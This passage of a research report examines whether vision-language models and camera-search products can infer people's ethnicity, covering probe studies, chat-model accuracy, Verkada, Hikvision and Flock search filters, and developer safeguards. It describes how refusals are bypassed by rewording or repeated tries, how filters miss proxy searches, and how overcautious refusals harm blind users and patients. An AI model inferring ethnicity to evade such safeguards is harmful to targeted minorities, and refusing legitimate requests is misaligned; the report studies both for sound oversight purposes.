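Both CLIP rows use the same embeddings, so the 35-point gap on white faces must come from the typed group names retrieving the information poorly, not from the information being missing. The last row is a rougher comparison because FairFace's classifier only had to separate white from non-white. The right-hand column pools six groups, which hides how well CLIP did on each.

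A second experiment tested what happens when the user chooses bad categories. The team added labels such as "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", along with several animals, and had CLIP classify 10,000 FairFace pictures. It put 16.5 per cent of the male faces and 9.8 per cent of the female faces into the crime categories. It put 35 per cent of children aged three to nine into either a crime or an animal category. When the team added the label "child" without changing the model, that share fell to 4.3 per cent.

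Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on 515 stills from surveillance cameras. It chose the right description of the scene 91.8 per cent of the time, but only 51.1 per cent when the options included a close but wrong description, such as a car park with a red car instead of a white one. On small details, such as whether someone was standing in a corner, it did little better than chance. They concluded that CLIP had little appeal for tasks like face recognition, where good specialised models already existed. But they thought it could make "bespoke, niche surveillance use cases" possible where no suitable model or dataset existed, and reduce the skill needed to build them. Detecting one ethnic minority was such a use case, at least for anyone without access to police records.

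### Traits that people can't see

Research on medical images suggests that models may be able to infer ethnicity even where a person can't see it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans in which radiologists generally can't see it. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

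The team then looked for an explanation but didn't find one. Body-mass index alone gave 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave at most 0.65. On chest X-rays, the networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with all of it. Prediction still worked on images filtered to leave only fine texture, with no recognisable anatomy. Even at a resolution of four by four pixels, it was better than chance.

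The result doesn't hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, but were much weaker on race and did badly when moved to another hospital. To predict race, the networks seemed to predict other characteristics that differ on average between racial groups and infer race from those.

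Neither study involved a foundation model, and both trained networks on race labels, so they can't show that a model learns this signal from general training. But Gichoya and colleagues show that a picture can contain information about a person's race that an expert would miss. Checking pictures by eye before releasing them, or blurring them, may therefore leave that information in place. In their test, networks still predicted race from blurred X-rays with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72.

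### What the embeddings contain

Whether someone can use a general model for ethnicity detection depends on whether its embeddings contain information about ethnicity, whether it will name a person's ethnicity, and whether its answers are accurate. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

Probes address only the first. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) used 41 publicly available models, without further training, to compute embeddings of face photographs. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings for 400 people and tested them on those for 100 others, rotating the groups five times. Annotators had sorted the people into four categories, and 76 per cent were labelled "Caucasian Latin". The table gives the best result for some of the models.

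| Model | What it learned from | Ethnicity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | Pictures and text | 95.8% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | Pictures and captions | 95.8% |
| DINOv2 Large | Pictures alone | 90.6% |
| Segment Anything | Outlines of objects | 76.0% |
| Always answering "Caucasian Latin" | Nothing | 76.0% |

DINOv2 was trained without captions or labels, so text isn't necessary for a model to encode demographic information, though it helps. Classifiers found no usable demographic information in the output of Segment Anything, which Meta trained to outline objects. Perhaps finding edges doesn't require telling people apart. The researchers also averaged the model's output down to 256 numbers, which may have discarded information. Training on pictures therefore doesn't inevitably lead a model to encode demographic information, but most of the models people would want to use do encode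 it, as do face-recognition embeddings.

The smallest category, "Asian Indian", made up 4.8 per cent of the set, so a classifier could be 95.2 per cent accurate overall while misclassifying every member of that category. Sony and colleagues don't report accuracy for each group.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) located neurons associated with seven racial categories in the image networks of CLIP and two chat models, InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) trained linear probes on models' internal representations to sort faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender. In the typical mistakes the paper lists for one layer, the probe got the age group wrong but the race and gender right.

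### From an embedding to an answer

Most people upload a picture to a chat model and ask about it, rather than working with embeddings directly. LLaVA-1.5, one such model, uses CLIP's image network unchanged and adds a small layer that converts its output into a form a language model can process. Sony and colleagues' probes scored 95.3 per cent on both CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, as expected given their shared image network. The language model therefore receives whatever CLIP's network has extracted about a face, and how it uses that information depends on its own training.

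Developers can train the language model to refuse such questions, but many of the models that researchers have tested answer them. Atabuzzaman and Thomas showed 1,988 FairFace pictures to six models of a recent design that fills in an answer all at once instead of word by word, and every model returned a valid racial label for every picture. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) gave four models photographs and asked for the person's age, gender, skin tone and country. The study counted refusals as errors, and no model, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused a question about a picture. *MMDT* (2025), a broad safety benchmark, found more variation. When asked for the ethnicity of people in selfies and identity photographs, a Claude model refused every time, while OpenAI's GPT-4V answered correctly for 82.8 per cent. The 435 pictures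 showed only 29 people, so that figure is weak evidence of how GPT-4V would do on anyone else.

Multimodal models may answer questions about a person even when the picture doesn't contain the answer. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) paired real faces with questions about hiring, law and health, using more than 100,000 pairs for each model. Some questions, such as what a person's qualifications were, could not be answered from the picture, and the right response was to say so. The models often inferred qualifications, illness or threat from the face instead, and the weakest did this on 99 per cent of the unanswerable questions. If such a model confidently names someone's ethnicity, its confidence is no evidence that it found anything in the face to support its answer.

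### How often the answers are right

The table compares chat models that had to choose from a list. The first row comes from *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), the next three from Atabuzzaman and Thomas, and the last three from Elobaid.

| Model | Choices | Correct | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Six racial groups | 76.4% | 17% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Seven racial groups | 69.3% | 14% |
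| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Seven racial groups | 68.4% | 14% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | Seven racial groups | About 23% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Six countries | 83.2% | 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni (3B) | Six countries | 38.9% | 17% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | Six countries | 17.5% | 17% |

The models differ more than a user could guess from the way they answer. Qwen 2.5 Omni correctly identified 98.8 per cent of the Americans, but it answered "USA" for two thirds of all the pictures. Phi-4 mostly answered "India". Gemini spread its answers fairly evenly over the six countries and got between 72 and 96 per cent right in each.

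Some of the accuracy comes from what surrounds the face. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested models on tightly cropped faces and again on looser crops. MMaDA-MixCoT gained almost 14 points overall from the looser crop, and 24 on East Asian faces. Elobaid tested Gemini on whole frames from videos recorded by people in several countries, so a wall socket or a piece of furniture may have helped it as much as anybody's features did. Country of origin is also not the same as ethnicity, though the difference might not matter to a police officer looking for foreigners.

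The language model can also fail to use information that the image network supplies. Atabuzzaman and Thomas compared two models that differ only in their language model, and one recognised 64 per cent of the Indian faces while the other recognised 25 per cent. A low score on the chat test therefore doesn't prove that the embeddings lack the information, and a company that wanted it could instead train a probe on the embeddings.

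### Clues outside the face

The ethnicity detection that Chinese vendors sold needed a face, or at least a body, while general models can also use everything else in the picture. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected photographs like those people post online, chosen so that the clues didn't come from showing the person directly. They had human annotators label what each picture revealed about its owner, then asked models to infer the same things. More capable models were more accurate. A developer who makes a model better at understanding pictures probably also makes it better at inferring private attributes, without intending to.

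Later work gives models more material about each person. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduces a benchmark of thousands of annotated photographs and a method that combines several pictures of one person into a profile. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) extends the problem to everyday personal videos and lists ethnicity, religion, health and political leanings among the traits at risk. It also notes that app providers already hold such videos and may have a motive to infer these traits from them.

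These studies cover many traits, and good results on one don't carry over to another. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that the models could help detect age group, gender and hair colour, which human annotators sometimes left out. All three are easy to see. Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a trait like ethnicity, since models that learned from similar web captions may share stereotypes.

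The direction of this research is bad news, though, for people who want to avoid being labelled. Covering the face defeats a face classifier but does little to hide a headscarf, a shop sign in Uyghur script or a prayer mat in the background, and a model trained on text about all of these can connect them.

### Do any tests cover a specific minority?

No published test appears to cover Uyghurs, Tibetans or another people that a government might want to separate from its neighbours in the same country. The public tests use the four groups of the face datasets, the six or seven groups of FairFace, or a short list of countries. Some of these groups are minorities somewhere, including "Black" and "Latino", the categories that matter most to many Americans who worry about racial profiling. Results are poor for Latino faces in particular.

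The broad results don't settle the question. CLIP did badly in 2021 at distinguishing similar categories, such as aircraft variants or flower species, and chat models in 2026 still often mistook Southeast Asian faces for East Asian ones. But larger models have done much better than small ones on country of origin, and companies have released stronger models since most of these tests. Nobody has published how often captions of web pictures in a training set name a particular minority, which presumably matters a good deal.

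Typing "Uyghur" as a caption would not show whether a model can recognise Uyghur faces, because softmax would return a percentage whether or not the caption fit, as it did for a hat in the empty car park. A proper test would need a collection of labelled Uyghur faces, which would be dangerous to create, and police could use a published ranking of models to choose which one to install. A developer could run the test privately, but outsiders couldn't check the result, as with NIST's tests on unreleased images.

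### What a caption saves

Under the older method, a vendor collected faces from the group it wanted to detect, labelled them, trained a classifier and tested it. With a multimodal foundation model, the vendor can write a caption instead of doing the first three steps.

Most of the saving in labelled pictures comes from the model's general training rather than from the caption. Radford and colleagues calculated how many labelled pictures per category a linear classifier using the same CLIP embeddings would need to match the zero-shot result. The median over their test datasets was 5.4, with a range from less than one to 184, so a typed caption typically replaced about five labelled pictures per category. General training helps more because a classifier for a new category can start from embeddings that already separate people in useful ways. In the test by Sony and colleagues, each classifier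 learned from 400 people, and if the groups were in proportion, only about 19 of them were "Asian Indian".

For broad groups, CLIP with typed captions can even beat a purpose-built tool. *VariFace* (2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with DeepFace on the 48,000 faces of RFW, which are split equally into four groups. CLIP labelled 92.6 per cent correctly and DeepFace 82.6 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours CLIP, because DeepFace can also answer "Middle Eastern" or "Latino Hispanic", and the researchers counted both as "Indian". A white face that DeepFace labelled Middle Eastern therefore counted as an error, while CLIP could not give that label. Still, anyone who wanted these broad labels would have had no reason to collect training data.

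A classifier made by typing captions still needs to be tested. A vendor with labelled faces can hold some back to measure how often its classifier is wrong, but someone who types a caption has no labelled faces to test it on, and gets a percentage that looks just like a tested one. In a search for a very small minority, most matches would be false alarms, and that person would have no way to know.

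The older method also left evidence in product manuals, which listed every value a product could return. A general model's documentation has no such list, because users type in their own categories.

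## Has natural-language video search brought ethnicity search back?

Natural-language video search lets people search camera footage by typing a description instead of choosing from a menu. These products run on vision-language models, so they can probably find people by broad ethnic group unless the vendor prevents it. Verkada and Flock Safety, two American companies, say they block such searches, but police have typed race into Flock's search box. Hikvision launched a similar product in 2025 and doesn't seem to have said whether it blocks any searches.

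### From footage to search results

Verkada, which sells cameras that connect to its own cloud service, added typed search in May 2024. Its *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* explains the engineering. Before anyone searches, the cameras detect people and vehicles and crop each one from the frame. An open-source version of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space, then turns each crop into an embedding, which the system stores by customer, date and time.

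When a user types "person wearing a green hat", CLIP turns those words into an embedding too. The system narrows the stored embeddings to the cameras and hours the user chose and computes a score for each one. If the query's embedding is q and the cut-out's is v, both n numbers long, the score is:

s = q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + qₙvₙ

The system lists the cut-outs with the highest scores first. One always comes top, even if nobody wore a green hat that day, so it also needs a threshold, which Verkada sets separately for each query based on how the scores are spread. In a white paper on the product, Verkada (2024) explains that it would rather show some false matches for users to weed out than miss a real one. That is a sensible choice for finding a stolen van, but in a search for a person, it means showing users people who don't fit the description.

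Verkada's system computes more than 800 million embeddings a day for over 31,000 organisations, which together run only thousands of searches a day. So it processes nearly everyone who passes the cameras, though users will search for very few of them. In the probe tests on face photographs, CLIP's embeddings held enough information to sort people into broad ethnic groups. Verkada's cut-outs often show a whole person from a distance, so their embeddings probably hold less of this information, but nobody has published a test.

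Older products, such as Verkada's previous search, offered a fixed list of attributes like clothing colour and vehicle type. A vendor that wanted to offer ethnicity had to train a classifier for it and add it to the list, which is how IPVM could find "Uyghurs" on a Hikvision camera page. With typed search, users can look for anything the model can match unless the vendor blocks it. In an interview for Stack Overflow's *Why build your own vector DB* (2025), a Verkada engineer said that the model had learned from two billion captioned images, "so it knows everything about the world". That is an exaggeration, but a vendor can't list everything that a model trained on so many images will find.

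### Verkada's filter

Verkada relies on query moderation, a filter that checks a search before the model answers it. It prohibits searches for a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religious beliefs, along with slurs, sexual content, names of public figures and subjective descriptions such as "wealthy". SecurityInfoWatch's *Verkada AI-powered search* adds that a customer's administrators can review their organisation's queries in an audit log.

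The filter compares each query with a list of banned words and phrases in several languages, and Verkada also uses OpenAI's moderation service. To catch queries the list would miss, Verkada adapted an open language model, Mistral-7B, and compared the adapted version with the original and GPT-4. The table converts Verkada's results into the two kinds of outcome a customer would notice.

| Filter | Inappropriate queries caught | Ordinary queries wrongly blocked |
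|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 87% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 6% |
| Verkada's adapted Mistral-7B | 79% | 1% |

Verkada wrote that its version beat both of the others, but the original Mistral-7B caught more of the inappropriate queries, though it also wrongly blocked far more ordinary ones. If customers typed 1,000 queries, ten of them inappropriate, the original would catch about nine and wrongly block 228 ordinary searches, whereas Verkada's version would catch about eight and wrongly block ten. Verkada said in its launch announcement that it didn't want moderation to be "overly restrictive", and few customers would put up with 228 refusals. The figures cover every prohibited category together, so they don't show how often a racial query gets through. The word list may stop some that the language model misses.

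The filter checks what the user typed before it reaches the model, and leaves the model and the stored embeddings unchanged. Verkada maintains the filter's list and can update it in minutes, so it can fix a gap as soon as somebody reports one, but it could also drop the ban just as quickly.

Each vendor decides what to prohibit. The camera maker VIVOTEK bans profanity, racial slurs and insults, according to its *Overview of AI Hub*, but that wouldn't stop a neutrally worded search for an ethnic group. Intel's *VLM Recall Search* sets out a ready-made design for searching recorded video in plain English, so new sellers also have less to build. A company that builds on it has to decide for itself whether to add a filter.

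### AcuSeek

In June 2025, Hikvision announced AcuSeek, a feature of its network video recorders, which store footage from a site's cameras (Hikvision, 2025). It works much like Verkada's search. According to Hikvision's *AcuSeek NVRs for AI Video Search*, the recorder stores a searchable profile of what the cameras capture, converts a typed query into a list of numbers and matches the two. The software runs on Guanlan, Hikvision's own family of large models. The more advanced recorders can search for objects "beyond pre-programmed categories". By September, Hikvision had added AcuSeek to two of its video management platforms, where searches can start from an image as well as from text.

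Hikvision markets AcuSeek to security staff and police. Its product page and blog post about AcuSeek don't mention a word filter or a list of prohibited searches, though the software may have one. No independent test of AcuSeek's limits appears to be public, so the public doesn't know how it responds to a search for "Uyghur".

Someone with a recorder could search for "Uyghur" and see whether the software refused, without needing any pictures of Uyghurs. This would show whether the software filters the word, but not whether its results were accurate. A recorder bought abroad might also behave differently from one sold to Chinese police, just as Alibaba's English-language service lacked the ethnicity check that its Chinese service had.

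Hikvision told its partners in 2023 that it "does not offer ethnic minority recognition". That statement could remain literally true of a recorder with no ethnicity field, even if a typed search for members of a minority worked well.

AcuSeek also differs from Verkada's service in who can supervise it. Hikvision promises that the customer's video "never leaves your network", which is an advantage for a business that doesn't want a vendor to hold its footage. But that also means Hikvision can't see what the customer searches for, and it would presumably need the customer to install an update before it could change a filter.

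### What police typed into Flock

Flock Safety is best known for cameras that read licence plates. It has about 120,000 cameras across the United States, and officers can search many agencies' cameras at once. Its typed search, FreeForm, also finds people, and Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". Searches for people need a full video camera, such as Flock's Condor, so they cover only part of the network.

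In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that US police had searched for people at least hundreds of times, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras. Some searches mentioned the person's race or signs of their politics. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes a search for a "white woman wearing grey shirt", followed by details of her hair, shorts and shoes. It also reports that Flock denies anyone can search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality.

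The data record only what an officer typed, so the search may not contradict the denial. Flock's software may have rejected the query, ignored the word "white" or treated it as a colour. Even if it did use the word as a race, the clothes and hair would have narrowed the results more. So the finding is good evidence that some officers want to include race in their searches, and weaker evidence that the software can find people by race.

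### What a word filter misses

A filter can't simply block "white" or "black", because users need those words to find a white van or a black hat. It has to work out from the rest of the sentence whether the word describes a person. "Uyghur" has no second meaning, so a simple list can block it. Word filters are therefore more reliable for narrow categories like those Chinese vendors sold than for the broad groups that matter most in American policing.

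Proxies are a bigger problem. A user who can't name a group can describe something associated with it, such as a headscarf. Vendors can hardly ban searches for clothing, because finding people by their clothes is much of what customers pay for. 404 Media found that a fake police department run by Flock, apparently to demonstrate the system, had searched for "Star of David". A search like that would mostly find Jewish people, even though it doesn't infer anyone's religion from their face.

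Searching for clothing is a crude way to find an ethnic group, because it misses members who dress like everybody else and picks up people from other groups who wear the same thing. But police aren't always looking for an ethnic group. In Xinjiang, a full beard could reportedly be enough to mark someone as a potential extremist, and a filter that blocks only the names of ethnic groups would still let an officer search for full beards.

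Lists of banned words also can't screen photos. Like AcuSeek, Verkada's *AI-Powered Search and Alerts* offers searches from an uploaded photo as well as a typed description. It isn't clear how much these photo searches would match people by ethnicity rather than by clothing.

Gaps in the filter will matter more as the search improves. Facilities Dive reported in July 2026 that Verkada had raised its search's score on one standard measure of ranking quality by 68 per cent. The measure covered how well the search handles space and time, not ethnicity, but a better model improves the results of any query that gets past the filter.

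### From searches to alerts

Besides searching recorded footage, some systems can send an alert as somebody walks past. Verkada lets customers write these alerts in their own words, and Flock has a version for police. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* describes how WIRED's reporters reconstructed part of Flock's interface from the code it sends to officers' browsers. They found an "AI-powered watch list" that lets officers mark part of a city and monitors the video cameras there until someone matches a description such as "person wearing scrubs".

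This is much closer to Dahua's "real-time Uyghur warnings" than an ordinary search is. The main difference is that Flock blocks some terms, including ones related to race, ethnicity and religion. Without that block, an officer could set up an alarm for people of a particular ethnicity by typing a sentence. In the EU, that would probably fall under the ban on inferring an individual's race from biometric data. Before using the software, officers must also accept a statement that begins "You are responsible for your searches".

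The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had warned about such alerts the year before. In *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, Stanley (2025) imagined a user typing "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood". Stanley argues that constant monitoring no longer requires paying a guard, because a large model could watch video for roughly ten cents an hour, or $2.40 a day for one camera, and that anyone who can write a sentence can now set up an alert. Stanley worries about the technology both when it fails and when it works. IPVM tested one such product and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad", and people may stop checking software that is right most of the time.

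Vendors can reply that working from descriptions is normal police work. Flock markets FreeForm as a way to "turn partial details into leads", and detectives looked through footage for a man in a cowboy hat long before software could. Witnesses often mention a suspect's race. This argument is a good defence of a search that follows a reported crime, uses several details and covers cameras near the scene, but not of a standing alert based on race alone, which isn't tied to a suspect and would flag every member of the group who walked past.

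Verkada and Flock don't use this argument to defend searching by race. Both say they prohibit it, even though an officer with a witness's description might have a fair reason to include race in a search. Software can't tell from a query whether there was a witness, so a blanket ban is easier to apply than a rule that depends on the officer's reason.

The defence also assumes that officers treat a match as a lead and check it. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, insists on this for licence plates and says people report fewer than nine errors per million alerts. The figure leaves out unreported errors, and Flock doesn't give one for descriptions of people, which are much vaguer than plate numbers. TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026) describes a Florida woman who spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera recorded her car, which was similar to one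 police were looking for, near a fatal crash.

### Who checks the searches

Flock tightened its controls in August 2026, after reports that officers had used the system to stalk people. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced the changes and called abuse of the technology "unacceptable" at any level. By the end of the year, every police customer must use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual activity to a supervisor, and officers must enter a case code for each search except in emergencies. Flock will also lock out users whose activity looks abnormal. Cities can choose which offences justify letting another agency search their cameras.

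These controls can catch some kinds of misuse. Kantra (2026) gives the example of an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. A Georgia sheriff credited Audit Assistance with exposing deputies accused of tracking people they knew. But the controls mainly check who is searching and why. An officer with a real case who adds a suspect's race to a description wouldn't look unusual, so stopping that search would still depend on the word filter.

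Flock told Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the company, that its customers decide whether a search was justified and that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse. Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, from the security industry's own professional body, points out that many of the new features depend on customers enforcing them. Chad Marlow of the ACLU is more sceptical, saying that Flock has tried limiting searches by offence before and that users easily got round the requirement to state a purpose.

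There is already evidence of how well customers police one another. A November 2025 analysis of Flock's audit logs by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that more than 80 agencies had run hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 with "roma" or a slur for Romani people in the stated reason. The officers were searching for licence plates and typed these words in the field for the search reason, so this wasn't ethnicity detection.

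Police in Irvine, California, said their searches concerned a series of organised thefts, and agreed that they should have used a case number or another term. Fairfax County in Virginia, with more than 150 such searches, said its detectives had to use the terms already attached to other agencies' cases. That may explain the wording, but it also means that police files had labelled the cases by ethnicity. In Texas, the Grand Prairie police entered the slur six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. EFF regards this as targeting a whole travelling community. The searches ran through thousands of other departments' systems, and apparently none of those departments objected.

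In September 2026 Flock said it had replaced the box with a drop-down menu of offences based on the FBI's crime categories. Officers now have to tie each search to a type of crime, which is an improvement. But a search once labelled "roma burglary" will now presumably be labelled "burglary", and outsiders won't be able to see that the officer had an ethnic group in mind.

Flock has also sharply reduced the information in its audit logs, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. Published logs can expose the people police are looking for, which is a legitimate concern, but Flock could address it by removing plate numbers and names while still publishing the descriptions officers type. Without those descriptions, outsiders can't check whether the filter on race works.

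## Which safeguards can a model developer apply, and do they hold?

A model's developer can add safeguards that reach every product built on the model, whereas a camera vendor's word filter covers only one product. The developer can choose the training data, train the model to refuse certain questions, remove a trait from the embeddings, set terms of use and monitor customers' accounts. Refusals do the most to limit ordinary users of a chat model. None of these measures reliably removes the model's ability to infer ethnicity, and developers have published almost no figures on how often their models decline to name a person's ethnicity.

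### Choosing the training data

Models like CLIP learn what ethnic groups look like partly because web captions name them. A developer could therefore remove some captioned pictures before training, such as every picture whose caption contains the word "Uyghur". The model would then have little to connect with the word, and a typed search for it would probably return poor results. But it would also be worse at recognising Uyghur food, script and music, or a news photograph about the detentions.

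After the deletion, the model could still learn to tell faces apart using the remaining pictures. Someone could then restore the category by training a small classifier on the embeddings of a modest number of labelled faces. The results for DINOv2, which learned without captions, support this.

The leading developers filter their data, but for other purposes. In the system card (a safety report published with a model) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes filtering to reduce personal information and to exclude sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions reducing personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists deduplication and classification among its methods but doesn't explain what the classifiers remove. None of these system cards reports how filtering affected the model's ability to infer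 traits. Filters for personal information probably look for details like addresses and phone numbers, so they would not remove a caption such as "Korean wedding".

### Training the model to refuse

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how the company first handled questions about people in pictures. OpenAI hired outside experts to provoke bad answers, a practice called red teaming, and had people review the resulting examples. It then trained the model to answer such prompts with a short refusal. If a user sent a photograph and asked "What is this person's personality type?", the model was supposed to reply "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

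OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, name sensitive traits such as age and race, or make "ungrounded inferences", which are conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as what job a woman in a photograph has. In OpenAI's own tests, the model refused all requests for ungrounded inferences and more than 98 per cent of requests to identify someone.

OpenAI said only that it had added refusals for "most instances" of requests to identify a person's race. It measured how accurately GPT-4V recognised race when choosing from five options, and found similar accuracy across groups. It described the model's refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect". GPT-4V's answers in the MMDT safety benchmark suggest that these refusals had large gaps, although the testers may have used a different version of the model.

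By April 2025, OpenAI's published tests of questions about people covered only identification and ungrounded inference. The table shows the scores from the cards, where 1 is perfect. Adversarial requests are written to trick the model.

| Model | Ungrounded inference | Naming a person's race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, September 2023 | 100% refused | No refusal rate |
| o3, April 2025 | 0.99, or 0.92 on adversarial requests | No refusal rate |
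| o4-mini, April 2025 | 0.95, or 0.81 on adversarial requests | No refusal rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No test named | No test named |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No test named | No test named |

The good scores for ungrounded inference don't establish how the models handle ethnicity. OpenAI counts an inference as ungrounded when the picture doesn't justify it. A photograph doesn't show a person's job, but the best chat models can choose the right broad racial group most of the time. As models improve, it becomes harder to call ethnicity an ungrounded inference, even though a correct label can do more harm than a wild guess.

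OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on prohibited requests that combine text with a picture, and found that it generally did better than its predecessor. The tests date from an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, gives their categories for GPT-5 as hate, extremism, illicit content, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. None of these categories covers inferring someone's ethnicity, unless a tester counts it as hate.

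Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without standing instructions, as a programmer might use it through the API, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of requests. In Anthropic's chat app, where standing instructions steer the model, the figure was 99.53 per cent. A company that wanted to sort faces would probably use the API and write its own instructions, so the lower figure is the better guide. However, Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In long conversations through the API, the model did worse than its predecessor on requests about tracking and surveillance.

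### How refusals fail

*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* notes earlier findings that simple rewording can get past safeguards against inferring private traits. Refusals may be inconsistent even when the wording stays the same. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent models each combination of photograph and request five times. OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with an identical request, and refusal rates also varied with the collection the photographs came from. The requests asked for changes to a photograph, so the study is only indirect evidence about questions that ask for a label.

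Because of this inconsistency, a refusal rate from a single try overstates the protection. If a model refuses nine times in ten and each try is independent, the chance of at least one answer in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. OpenAI allows for this in one of its tests on GPT-6 Astra, which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attacks. A similar test for ethnicity would be more informative than the average refusal rate.

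Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) measured refusal rates for six models across five demographic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8 per cent of the time for Asian people, 36.6 per cent for white people and 35.4 per cent for Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7 per cent of the time for Asian people and 49.1 per cent for Middle Eastern people. The other four models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2 per cent of the time for any group. So two of the models protected and inconvenienced some groups more than others, and the other four offered hardly any protection on these questions.

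### What refusing too much costs

Refusal training tends to make a model more cautious about harmless requests too. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured refusals on 1,319 harmless requests and 655 harmful ones. Attaching a blank picture to the harmless requests raised the refusal rate of Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, from 4.5 to 15.6 per cent, and that of Qwen3-VL-2B from 40.0 to 74.1 per cent. With the blank picture, Gemma also refused more of the harmful requests, 92.5 per cent instead of 76.9. A blank picture contains no information about the request, so it made the models readier to refuse without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

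Safeguards that restrict descriptions of people also disadvantage blind users. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people with impaired vision, used GPT-4V to build a service that describes users' photographs. By September 2023, its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what they and the people they met looked like, which sighted people can see for themselves.

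OpenAI responded by designing an exception that would let the service describe faces without naming anyone, and left open whether blind users should have special rules more generally. The exception seems reasonable because someone asking about a few friends poses little risk, while a camera system would need labels for thousands of strangers. But a description of a person's skin, hair and features contains much of what a customer would need to sort people by ethnicity, so the exception is safe only if OpenAI also controls who can use it and how much.

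Medicine is another area where appearance can matter, since a rash may look different on dark skin. In 2023 OpenAI considered GPT-4V unfit for any medical function, so refusing medical questions deprived users of little. Refusals withhold more as models become more useful to doctors, and uneven refusals would withhold that help unfairly. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models for a diagnosis from a medical image that wasn't attached, varying the patient's description across 13 demographic versions. The models should have refused, but they sometimes invented a diagnosis. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, whether they refused depended on the patient's description. For Claude and skin images the association was 0.92, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a complete link). The study measured only failures to refuse, but a model given real images might just as arbitrarily deny some patients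 an answer that it gives to others.

Refusals also hinder researchers looking for bias. If a model refuses to choose between two people in a photograph, an auditor can't tell whether it would have favoured one race. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared 300 prompts from four recent benchmarks with its own prompts and found that models refused many of the benchmark prompts.

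One audit avoided refusals by presenting the photograph as information about the user and then asking for something unrelated, such as a story or an explanation of a term. No model refused, and the auditors could compare the responses given to different people. This method allows bias audits without removing the refusals, but it doesn't measure how well a model can label ethnicity. To measure that, an outsider still needs the model to label ethnicity when asked.

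### Removing the trait from the embeddings

A developer can also try to change the embeddings themselves, so that a classifier trained on them can't find the trait. The best-known method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. The developer needs a set of embeddings with a label for the trait and computes one correction, which it then applies to every embedding:

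r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is the original embedding and μ is the average embedding. W rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the trait, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes that part and changes the embedding as little as possible.

After the correction, the average embedding is the same for people with and without the trait. *LEACE* proves that this equality is both necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier, meaning one that only adds up weighted numbers, from predicting the trait better than it could by ignoring the embedding. But a classifier that combines the numbers in other ways may still detect the trait.

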